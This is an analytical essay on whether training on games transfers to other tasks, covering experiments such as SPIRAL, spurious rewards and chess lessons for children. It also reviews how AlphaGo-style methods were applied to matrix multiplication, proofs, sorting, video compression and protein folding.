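Games can also provide evidence about learning itself, even when no trained player is applied to another task. Kronrod had this use in mind when he called chess a fruit fly. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. Andy Jones chose Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) because changing the board's size changes the game's difficulty and nothing else. He trained many AlphaZero-style networks, each on a single board size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

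Strength improved regularly with training computation until play was close to perfect. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, fitted its own formula to Jones's data. If two players have trained with computation *C₁* and *C₂*, the first should win with probability

C₁^α / (C₁^α + C₂^α)

where *α* is about 1.3 for Hex. A player with twice the training computation of its opponent should therefore win about 71% of the time, and one with ten times as much about 95%.

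Jones also found that results on small boards predicted how much computation a larger board would need, even though the players themselves did not transfer between boards. The prediction error fell exponentially as he added more small boards. The predictions worked because the larger board was the same problem at a greater size, a basis that a forecast from Hex to warehouse robots would lack.

Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut the computation used for search during play by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength, until almost no search remained. Suppose training a player takes *T* units of computation and its searches will take *S* units over its lifetime. Training it with ten times as much computation adds 9*T* and saves 14/15 of *S*, which reduces the total only if *S* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. A player that will be used rarely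 is therefore more efficient with less training and more search.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later used Jones's data to show that the benefit of search is predictable too. The network had trained with 64 positions per search. A curve fitted to its strength with less search accurately predicted its strength with more.

A similar trade-off later appeared in language models. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved more competition mathematics problems with either more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses of computation more directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. With the same total computation, a small model that worked longer on each problem could outperform a model 14 times larger, provided the small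 model already solved such problems some of the time.

Hex was thus a useful guide to whether computation in training can be traded for computation at the time of use, but it didn't give the rate for language models. Jones could measure a single rate because every game of Hex had the same rules and an exact result. In language models the rate varies with the question, and Snell and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, a larger model helped more than extra computation per answer.

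## Experiments that train on games and test on something else

Researchers have trained networks on a game, or on data from a simple rule, and then tested them on a different kind of task. This is a harder test than moving from one board game to another, where a network may have learned only about board games. Some of the networks were small, and others were large language models that had already learned from huge amounts of human text. That earlier training matters because a language model can get better at mathematics after playing a game without having learned any mathematics from the game.

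### Pre-training on cellular automata

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn something general from cellular automata. They trained a separate network on each of many elementary rules, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each example contained 60 successive rows of 100 cells, and the network had to predict the next row or, in other runs, the row five steps ahead.

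They then froze the network's inner layers and trained only a new input layer and output layer for each test. In two of the tests, the network had to continue a sequence of coloured shapes on a grid. In the easy version, squares changed colour in a fixed order, while in the hard version, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved together. A third test was to predict the next move in online chess games between strong players, and a fourth was to find the best move in Nim. Almost every network eventually mastered the shape sequences, so the team compared how quickly each one reached 80% accuracy. For Nim, they lowered the threshold to 20% because most networks never got beyond that.

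Networks trained on rules with more complex output tended to do better on all four tests. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for the easy shapes, 0.39 for the hard shapes, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. A straight-line relationship accounts for 53% of the variation in performance on the easy shapes, but only 15% on the hard shapes and 19% on chess (these shares are the squares of the correlations). Some rules with very disordered output, such as 105 and 150, led to poor results on the harder tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data are complex but still have structure to find.

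Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to these rules being too random to predict. This explanation is incomplete, because under every elementary rule a table with eight entries determines the next row from the current one. A network could learn the table and ignore all earlier rows, but the networks trained on more complex rules drew more heavily on earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining information over time in this way is what helps on other tasks. Consistent with this idea, when they shuffled the order of the rows in a control experiment, the networks learned the easy shapes much more slowly.

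The experiment is good evidence that training on meaningless data can prepare a network for other tasks. It doesn't show how large the benefit is compared with training on text, because the baseline was a network with random weights. The results for Nim also show how limited the preparation was, since a person can work out the best move every time with pencil and paper. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity, but none of their tests required knowledge about the world.

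### The same chess games in two orders

Zhang and colleagues changed the rule that produced the data, while Finzi and colleagues changed only the order in which a network read the data. Finzi's group wrote chess games in two ways, with the moves followed by the final position, or with the final position followed by the moves. With the moves first, the network can work out the final position by following them. With the position first, it has to infer how the players might have reached it, which is much harder. The networks that read the position first made larger prediction errors during training, but the data had higher epiplexity in this order, meaning that there was more structure for the networks to learn.

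The team then fine-tuned both kinds of network, or trained them a little further, on two new tasks: finding the best move in chess puzzles and judging how far ahead one side was in a position. The networks that had read the position first were better at judging positions but no better at puzzles. A likely reason is that judging a position relies on the same understanding of the board as working out how it arose.

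More learnable structure therefore helped on one of the two tasks. The experiment shows that how a game is presented affects what a network learns from it, but because both tasks were chess, it provides no evidence about tasks outside the game.

### Language models that play against themselves

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of exam questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and a range of academic subjects. Each model played against itself. On each turn, it wrote out its reasoning and then its move, and the rules of the game determined the winner. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each and used no exam questions.

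Going first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so winning from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. The team therefore kept a running average *b* of the results for each game and seat. After a game with result *R*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the training procedure used

A = R − b

A positive *A* makes the reasoning and moves from that seat more likely, and a negative *A* makes them less likely. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their math accuracy fell from 35% to 12%.

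Every model improved with the correction. The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets of questions. For comparison, the team trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning performances by a larger model in the same games.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 points |
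| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 points |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 points |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 points |

The smaller Qwen3 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 9.6% to 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is about three more correct answers out of 30.

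Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned ways of reasoning in the games and applied them to mathematics. They used another language model to look for three patterns in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Both kinds of reasoning are useful in mathematics, and the models' scores rose as the patterns became more common. However, this does not show that the patterns came from the games, because the models had been trained on plenty of mathematical reasoning before they played any games.

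Several of the team's results suggest that training on games mostly brought out abilities the models already had. The three models with large gains were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The other two had already had such training, and they gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points. Before training on games, the base model won fewer matches of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent than a player choosing moves at random, so its problem was probably more basic than poor strategy, such as failing to give legal moves in the required form. After training on all three games, it won 59.5% of its matches across six games, three of them new to it. The instruction-tuned version of the model won 57.6% without this training.

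Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen3 model's exam average to 43.4%, which accounts for 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained. Each of the game's two players gets one of three cards, so there are only six possible deals, and a mathematician can write out the best strategies in a few lines. Such a small game seems unlikely to teach a model much that is useful for competition mathematics, but training on it could get the model to set out its reasoning and finish with a clear answer.

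Results from training language models on chess are consistent with this explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) rewarded models according to how highly a separate chess network rated their moves. This often worked better than rewarding only the best move, but every model stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers found evidence that the models' understanding of chess was too weak to begin with and that reinforcement learning alone might not make up for it. Their main results are about chess, so they do not show whether training on chess helps with anything else.

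Two later projects have extended the self-play method, but neither is an exact replication because both change it. *Stratagem* (2026) changes how much weight training gives to different games and reports improvements in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up self-play with synthesised games, which could reduce the dependence on a few hand-picked games. Liu and colleagues had named that dependence as a limitation, and also noted that their models' gains levelled off during longer training.

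### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* why a gain after reinforcement learning can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems. When they rewarded correct answers, its accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test rose by 29.1 percentage points. It also rose by 21.4 points when a coin flip decided each reward, and by 24.1 points when they rewarded only certain wrong answers.

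Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability that the training brought out. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote a short program as part of its reasoning, though it could not run the program. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, including training with random rewards.

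This habit accounts for only part of the improvement. At 65% code, the average accuracy is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0, or 49.4%. If each kind of answer had stayed equally accurate, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the average to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must come from each kind of answer becoming more accurate.

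In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can favour a habit. Many training procedures use clipping, which stops adjusting a word's probability once it has changed by a fixed proportion, often 20%. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A word with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops an increase, though it can stop a decrease once the probability falls to 0.68. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping removes some of the downward pushes on high-probability words and none of the upward ones, so on balance the model does more of what it already did most often.

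Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect of random rewards on MATH-500 and argues that the model had already seen the test problems. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model could complete 54.6% of the test's problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta. The review also mentions work that found that the bias from clipping was too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, and the review treats the question as open.

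The effect also depends on the model. Random rewards usually failed to help Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and made some of them worse. Results from one model family therefore cannot show that a method works in general. But models other than Qwen can also improve without meaningful training problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo2 with random rewards on strings of random words and word fragments. The model improved at mathematics if the instruction to solve a mathematics problem stayed in front of each string. If a meaningless string can serve as a training problem, a game might improve a model's mathematics for reasons unrelated to the game.

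### The control that a game study needs

To find out whether the game matters, researchers need to train a second copy of the model in exactly the same way, but with rewards that do not depend on how well it plays. They could do this by shuffling the results among the games in each batch, so that the model plays the same games, receives the same instructions and is rewarded as often. If a model scored 34% on a mathematics test before training, 44% after normal training and 42% after training with shuffled results, only two of the ten points gained would be due to rewarding good play.

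Liu and colleagues gave a different answer to this problem. They trained a model against an opponent that moved at random and found that its performance collapsed. They compared this to training with random rewards and concluded that random rewards could not explain their results. But a random opponent does not make the reward random, because sensible play still wins more often than foolish play.

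They also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and saw smaller gains than with self-play. They take this as evidence that reasoning develops because the opponent keeps improving. A simpler possibility is that the model learned less because it lost every game to Gemini early in training. If *R* is always −1, the running average *b* also approaches −1, and *A* = *R* − *b* approaches zero, so the model hardly changes. In self-play, the win rate stayed between 50% and 52%, which kept *A* large throughout. The two models therefore differed in how much training they effectively received, as well as in their opponents.

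Shuffling the results would separate these explanations, since it would keep the win rate at about half. This control would be particularly useful because the training settings included clipping at 20%, so the bias that Shao and colleagues describe could have operated. The differences between models also suggest that earlier training was important. Octothinker, a Llama model that its developers had trained further on mathematical text, gained 8.0 points, while an ordinary Llama model gained 2.0. However, the ordinary model had already learned to follow instructions, so the mathematical text may not explain all of the difference.

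The smaller gains are better evidence that the games themselves helped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved slightly on all eight sets of questions, and random rewards usually do not help models in its family. The smaller Qwen3 model also gained 7.1 points on the 2025 AIME, where random rewards had barely changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. This is only a hint, because the gain amounts to about two extra problems out of 30 and the random-reward result comes from a different model.

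### Snake and rotated objects

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of visual games, did include a random control. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 by 10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. A program generated 36,000 examples of each game with the correct answers, and the model trained on these instead of learning by self-play.

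After training on both games, the model's average on three tests of visual mathematics rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained on mathematics from the same starting point, scored 50.1%. Game training did about as well as mathematics training, though neither helped much. The largest gain was on questions about counting and arithmetic in pictures of coloured blocks, where the average rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. MM-Eureka reached 79.3% on those questions without game training, so games do not seem necessary for the gain.

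The team then varied the training on Snake. The table gives average accuracy on each group of tests.

| Training | Visual mathematics | Block pictures | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Snake, full version | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| Snake, without hints on how to reason | 48.0% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| Snake, with random moves as the correct answers | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
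| Imitation of the correct answers | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |

When random moves were treated as the correct answers, nearly all of the gain on the block pictures disappeared, and so did the gain in visual mathematics. About a quarter of the gain in geometry remained. This is strong evidence that correct rewards mattered for this model. The control may be slightly too weak, because a random answer earns rewards less often. If both moves had to match, a guess among four moves would succeed one time in 12. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards still worked when they were rare, but the speed of improvement varied, so a longer control run might have produced larger gains.

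The random control does not show which part of the training was useful. The full version of Snake came with hints from another language model, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without the hints, the gain in visual mathematics fell from 1.7 points to 0.3, while the gain on the block pictures barely changed. The hints described mathematical reasoning in words, so most of the small gain in mathematics depended on something that is not part of Snake.

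Different games seemed to help with different problems. Snake helped more with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. One would expect this if the model had practised a specific skill in each game. It also suggests that the transfer was narrow, because the model improved most on problems that resembled the game.

### Gains from answer format

A model can score higher without giving better answers if it learns to write them where the scoring program looks. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect in models that other researchers had trained on mathematics. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a box, a typesetting command that mathematicians use to mark a result. In one example, a question about running speed, the original model wrote that the correct answer was B, and the trained model put B in a box. Both were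 right, but a program that reads only boxes marked the original model wrong.

Lyu compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, scoring their outputs in two ways. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the usual scoring programs, but only 4.0 points with a program that also recognised answers in ordinary text. Over 80% of the apparent improvement was therefore a change of format. When Lyu had language models read the answers instead, the share due to format was 77%. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain was due to format.

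None of these models had trained on games, so the figures do not apply directly to models that have. But game training can also teach format. When the self-play models of Liu and colleagues stopped reasoning, they produced only a boxed move, such as "bet", which suggests that they had learned the format that mathematics scoring programs look for. Octothinker's largest gain was 18.5 points, on a multiple-choice test of many subjects, compared with 3.0 on MATH-500. Either better reasoning or better command of the format could explain the difference.

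Answer format may also have affected Xie and colleagues' comparison with MM-Eureka. They report that their model scored 28.7 points higher on geometry. But MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, while the model it was trained from scored 45.6%. The more likely explanation is that the scoring program could not read MM-Eureka's answers, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at geometry.

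Researchers can easily check for this by scoring the saved answers again with a second program. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu recommend another easy check: showing the original model a few worked examples in its instructions. If this raises its score as much as reinforcement learning does, the training has added little. Liu and colleagues did this for the Qwen3 base models on the two tests outside mathematics. The smaller model still gained 9.5 and 11.3 points, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot easily explain all of its improvement.

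### Chess lessons for children

Educators have asked the same question about people for much longer. Many schools teach chess in the hope that it will improve children's mathematics. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016) and found that chess lessons raised mathematics scores by about 0.38 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 65th.

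They also found a serious weakness in the studies. Almost all compared children who learned chess with children who just continued with school. The chess players had a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and extra attention, any of which could have raised their scores. An active control group, which learns a different new activity, would separate these effects from those of chess itself. Random rewards serve much the same purpose in experiments on language models.

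The largest trial had no active control and still found no benefit. John Jerrim and colleagues (2016), in *Chess in Schools*, randomly assigned 100 English primary schools either to give pupils aged nine and ten 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as normal. About 4,000 children took part. In national tests a year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in mathematics, and chess had no effect on reading or science either. The lack of an active control cannot explain this result, because extra attention should have favoured the chess players. But the lessons may have had a short-lived effect that faded before the tests.

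These results justify some scepticism about broad benefits from games, but they are weak evidence about language models. A child who learns chess already knows how to write down an answer, whereas a base model may improve a lot just from learning to do that. A child also plays far fewer games in thirty hours of lessons than a model can play in training.

Sala and Gobet later ran two experiments with active controls, in *Does Chess Instruction Improve Mathematical Problem-Solving Ability?* (2017). In the first, which had 233 pupils, children who learned chess did no better at mathematics than those who learned checkers or had no extra lessons. In the second, which had 52 children, the active control group learned Go and scored slightly lower in mathematics than both other groups. The differences were not statistically significant, and with so few children the experiment could easily have missed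 a small effect in either direction.

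## What happened when Go methods were applied outside games

Methods developed for Go can be useful elsewhere even when skill at Go does not transfer. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that DeepMind had used AlphaGo's approach in many areas of science and mathematics since the Seoul match. That approach combined policy and value networks, tree search, self-play and an exact simulator. Some of the projects he credits to AlphaGo used nearly all of these components, and others used very few.

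### Matrix multiplication as a one-player game

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the computing in graphics, physics and neural networks. The standard method taught in school takes eight multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, because it adds some entries together before multiplying. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method avoids a larger share of the multiplications as the matrices get bigger. Two 4 × 4 matrices, each treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

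Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. For 2 × 2 matrices, the board is a 4 × 4 × 4 block of cells. Each cell stands for one entry of the first matrix, one entry of the second and one entry of the answer. The eight cells where the product of the first two entries is part of the third start at 1, and the rest start at 0. In each move, the player chooses which entries of the first matrix to add up, which entries of the second to add up, and which entries of the answer receive the product of the two sums. The program then subtracts this contribution from the board. Once every cell is zero, the moves form a correct multiplication method that uses one multiplication per move.

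Clearing a single 1 with each move reproduces the school method in eight moves. One of Strassen's seven moves adds the top-left and bottom-right entries of each matrix, multiplies the two sums, and puts the result in the same two corners of the answer. Played first, it clears two of the 1s but turns six zeros into −1s. The board looks worse, and only the rest of the sequence shows that the move was good. Sacrificing stones in Go can look like a loss in the same way, and a value network can learn to recognise such moves from finished games.

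The program, AlphaTensor, lost one point per move, plus a penalty if it ran out of moves before clearing the board. Its search closely followed AlphaZero's, but most interesting cases have more than 10¹² possible moves, so AlphaTensor sampled moves from its network instead of listing them all. It also judged positions by their better outcomes rather than the average, because the team needed only one good method and the game involves no chance.

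Finding a short solution for a given board is hard, but it is easy to pick random moves and work out which board they would clear. The team made 5 million solved boards this way. Training on these together with the program's own games worked much better than training on either alone.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applied recursively to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method needs 47⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or 22% fewer. It does not work for ordinary numbers. For those, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76, and combinations of its methods improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes. A single network handled every size up to 5 × 5 and performed better because it had trained on all of them, so some skill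 transferred between closely related problems.

The team also added running time, measured on a particular chip, to the reward. AlphaTensor then found methods that ran faster on that chip than Strassen's, though they did less well on a different chip. A score can therefore come from a physical measurement as well as from rules, if the measurement is quick and reliable.

Other approaches soon improved on some of these results. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 and reduced it to 95 without a neural network. AlphaTensor therefore shows that Go methods can work on this problem, but not that they are necessary for it.

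### Proofs with a program as referee

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs, and a small program at its core verifies every step. Users build a proof with commands called tactics. To prove that some prime number is larger than *n*, a user might tell Lean to let *p* be the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. Lean then displays the facts established so far and what the user still has to prove.

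*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treated this display as a board position and the tactics as moves. Its program, AlphaProof, uses a 3-billion-parameter network to read the display, write candidate tactics as text, and estimate how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and explores the promising branches further. The program loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

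AlphaProof's search needed one major change, because a tactic can split a problem into parts that must all be proved. The program values such a position by its longest part. If one part needs three more steps and another needs seven, the value is −7, not −10. This rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Self-play in Go starts from the same position every game and reaches the others from there, but mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Faulty translations were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and Lean would verify the result.

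AlphaProof resembles the 2016 AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero in its use of human knowledge. Before any reinforcement learning, its network trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text and learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. The reinforcement learning then took about 80,000 chip-days.

On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one chip and 43.7% with 12 hours. For harder problems, it generated many variations of each problem and trained on them before trying again. Using this method for 500 chip-days per problem raised the figure to 58.3%. The first gain of about 10 points took 360 times as much computation, and the next gain of about 15 points took another 1,000 times as much. On problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, AlphaProof solved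 56.1%, compared with 5.3% for the next best program.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each one it solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

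AlphaProof is the strongest evidence that the method works outside games, since the search, the two kinds of network output and the training on verified results all carried over. But Lean, like the rules of Go, provides an exact next position after each step and an indisputable result. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics adds new ones, and that giving a program a sense of which mathematics is interesting remains an open problem. Lean doesn't solve that problem, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

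### Sorting routines and evolved programs

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), AlphaDev plays a similar one-player game, building short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. The reward depended on correctness on test inputs and on either the routine's length or its measured speed. AlphaDev's routine for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, compared with 46 for the human benchmark, and its routine for three has 17 instead of 18.

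AlphaDev shortened the standard routines by using details that people had overlooked. In one place, the standard routine computes the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. Computing the smaller of A and B is enough, and it saves an instruction. The maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people use, adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers.

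Hassabis also compares AlphaGo's search for moves with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025 that searches for programs, though the resemblance is looser. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini to edit a program, runs the result, and scores it with an evaluator that people wrote for the problem. High-scoring programs go into a collection that supplies examples for later prompts. This is an evolutionary search guided by a language model whose weights stay fixed, and it has no value network or tree of moves. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

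Another system on Hassabis's list, the AI co-scientist, has language-model agents debate scientific hypotheses. In a test at Imperial College London, it arrived at an explanation of antimicrobial resistance that researchers there had spent years developing. The agents compete like players in a game, but a language model's preference between two hypotheses is much less reliable than a proof check in Lean or the result of a Go game, and only an experiment can show whether the preferred hypothesis is right.

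### Video, cooling and fusion

MuZero's first commercial use was video compression. The compressor sets how much detail to keep in each frame, and data used for one frame leaves less for the rest. DeepMind's researchers replaced the opponent with the program's own record, so the program scored +1 if it did better on a video than its recent average and −1 if it did worse. In a 2022 study, it needed about 6% less data than the standard method for the same quality, and a version used on part of YouTube's traffic saved about 4%. The program trained on the actual compression software, so the simulator matched the real task.

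Cooling a data centre is a more open problem. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists it among the tasks that reinforcement learning had mastered in simulators, citing DeepMind's 2016 announcement of a 40% cut in Google's cooling bill. But that system had no exact simulator. Its networks learned from sensor logs to predict how settings would affect energy use, and operators could use those predictions to choose settings. A later version controlled the equipment directly, within limits set by people. In 2022, another DeepMind team reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. Electricity meters provided a clear measure of success, which partly made up for the lack of an exact simulator.

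For fusion research, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The network learned to adjust 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second through reinforcement learning in an approximate physics simulator, then controlled the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not choose its actions with a tree search, which would have been too slow for controlling the plasma and was not used in training either.

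### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is the most important scientific result that Hassabis traces back to AlphaGo, and it has the least in common with AlphaGo's method. Its designers trained it mainly by correcting its predictions toward measured protein shapes. Its network compares a protein's amino-acid sequence with related sequences from other species for clues about which parts touch, then refines its prediction over several passes. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not play against itself, learn from a reward for winning, or search a tree of possible foldings.

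One part of the training looks a little like self-play. The designers had an early version predict about 350,000 unmeasured shapes, then trained the final network on both the high-confidence predictions and the measured shapes. But no rule or experiment verified those predictions, so the network's only evidence about real shapes came from the measured ones.

In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins whose measured structures the organisers had not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group. DeepMind has since released a database of about 200 million predicted structures, and Hassabis reports that over 3 million researchers use it.

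AlphaFold's success is evidence that neural networks can exploit regularities in an enormous space of possibilities, but not that AlphaGo's search or self-play transfers to biology. AlphaGo may still have helped AlphaFold by giving DeepMind confidence, money and experienced staff, though these effects on the company don't show whether proteins resemble Go.

The table compares the applications. Only AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof and the MuZero compressor used a tree search like AlphaZero's.

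| Application | Exact rules or simulator | Checkable reward | Source of data | Measured result | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Yes, arithmetic | Number of multiplications, or running time | Its own games and 5 million random examples | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4 × 4 matrices, modulo 2 | Not known |
| AlphaDev | Yes, processor instructions | Correct output and speed | Its own attempts | 42 instructions instead of 46 to sort five numbers | Yes, in a C++ library |
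| AlphaProof | Yes, Lean | Verified proof | Human text and proofs, then its own attempts | Three of five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad | As a research tool |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, it runs the programs | Score from a written evaluator | A language model trained on human data, and its own programs | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | Yes, at Google |
| MuZero for video | Yes, the compression software | Data used at a given quality | Its own attempts | About 6% less data in tests | Yes, on part of YouTube |
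| Data-centre cooling | No | Metered energy use | Sensor logs | 40% less energy for cooling | Yes, at Google |
| Tokamak control | Approximate | Distance from the target shape | Simulated runs | Held several plasma shapes on a real machine | Experiments only |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | Match with measured structures | About 170,000 measured structures | Median error of 0.96 ångströms | Yes, as a public database |

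In every row of the table, people could define a good result in advance and measure it. An exact simulator was less essential, since logs or measured examples sometimes replaced it. The table lists successes, chosen partly because DeepMind publicised them, so it cannot show how often the method fails.

### Checkable rewards in language models

The widest use of reinforcement learning since AlphaGo has been in language models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason by rewarding results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that an experimental version, R1-Zero, learned without imitating worked solutions. A program compared R1-Zero's answers to mathematics problems with the known results, ran the code it wrote, and checked that it used the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the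 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from under 16% to over 70%.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*. The training procedure then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and makes every word of answer *i* more likely if *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems of suitable difficulty, which self-play provided automatically in Go.

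This procedure resembles the self-play stage of the original AlphaGo, which made all of the winner's moves more likely. AlphaGo Zero replaced that stage with training on targets from a search, so language models mostly use the older, cruder method. They also start from a vast amount of human text, and the experiments with random rewards suggest that part of the gain may come from abilities they had already learned from it.

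DeepSeek also needed more than checkable rewards to build a usable product. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To train the full R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with imitation of selected examples. For tasks such as writing, where no program can verify the result, it based rewards on ratings from a network trained on people's preferences. According to the survey, this was feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

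### Assigning credit to single steps

Eric Jang, the robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 why rewarding whole answers is inefficient. Suppose a program wins 51 games out of 100 against an equal opponent because it found one better move. If it makes 150 moves per game, training rewards all 7,650 moves it made in the games it won. Jang thinks the program should ideally learn only from the move that made the difference. A language model's answer can be more than 100,000 tokens long, which makes the useful steps even harder to identify.

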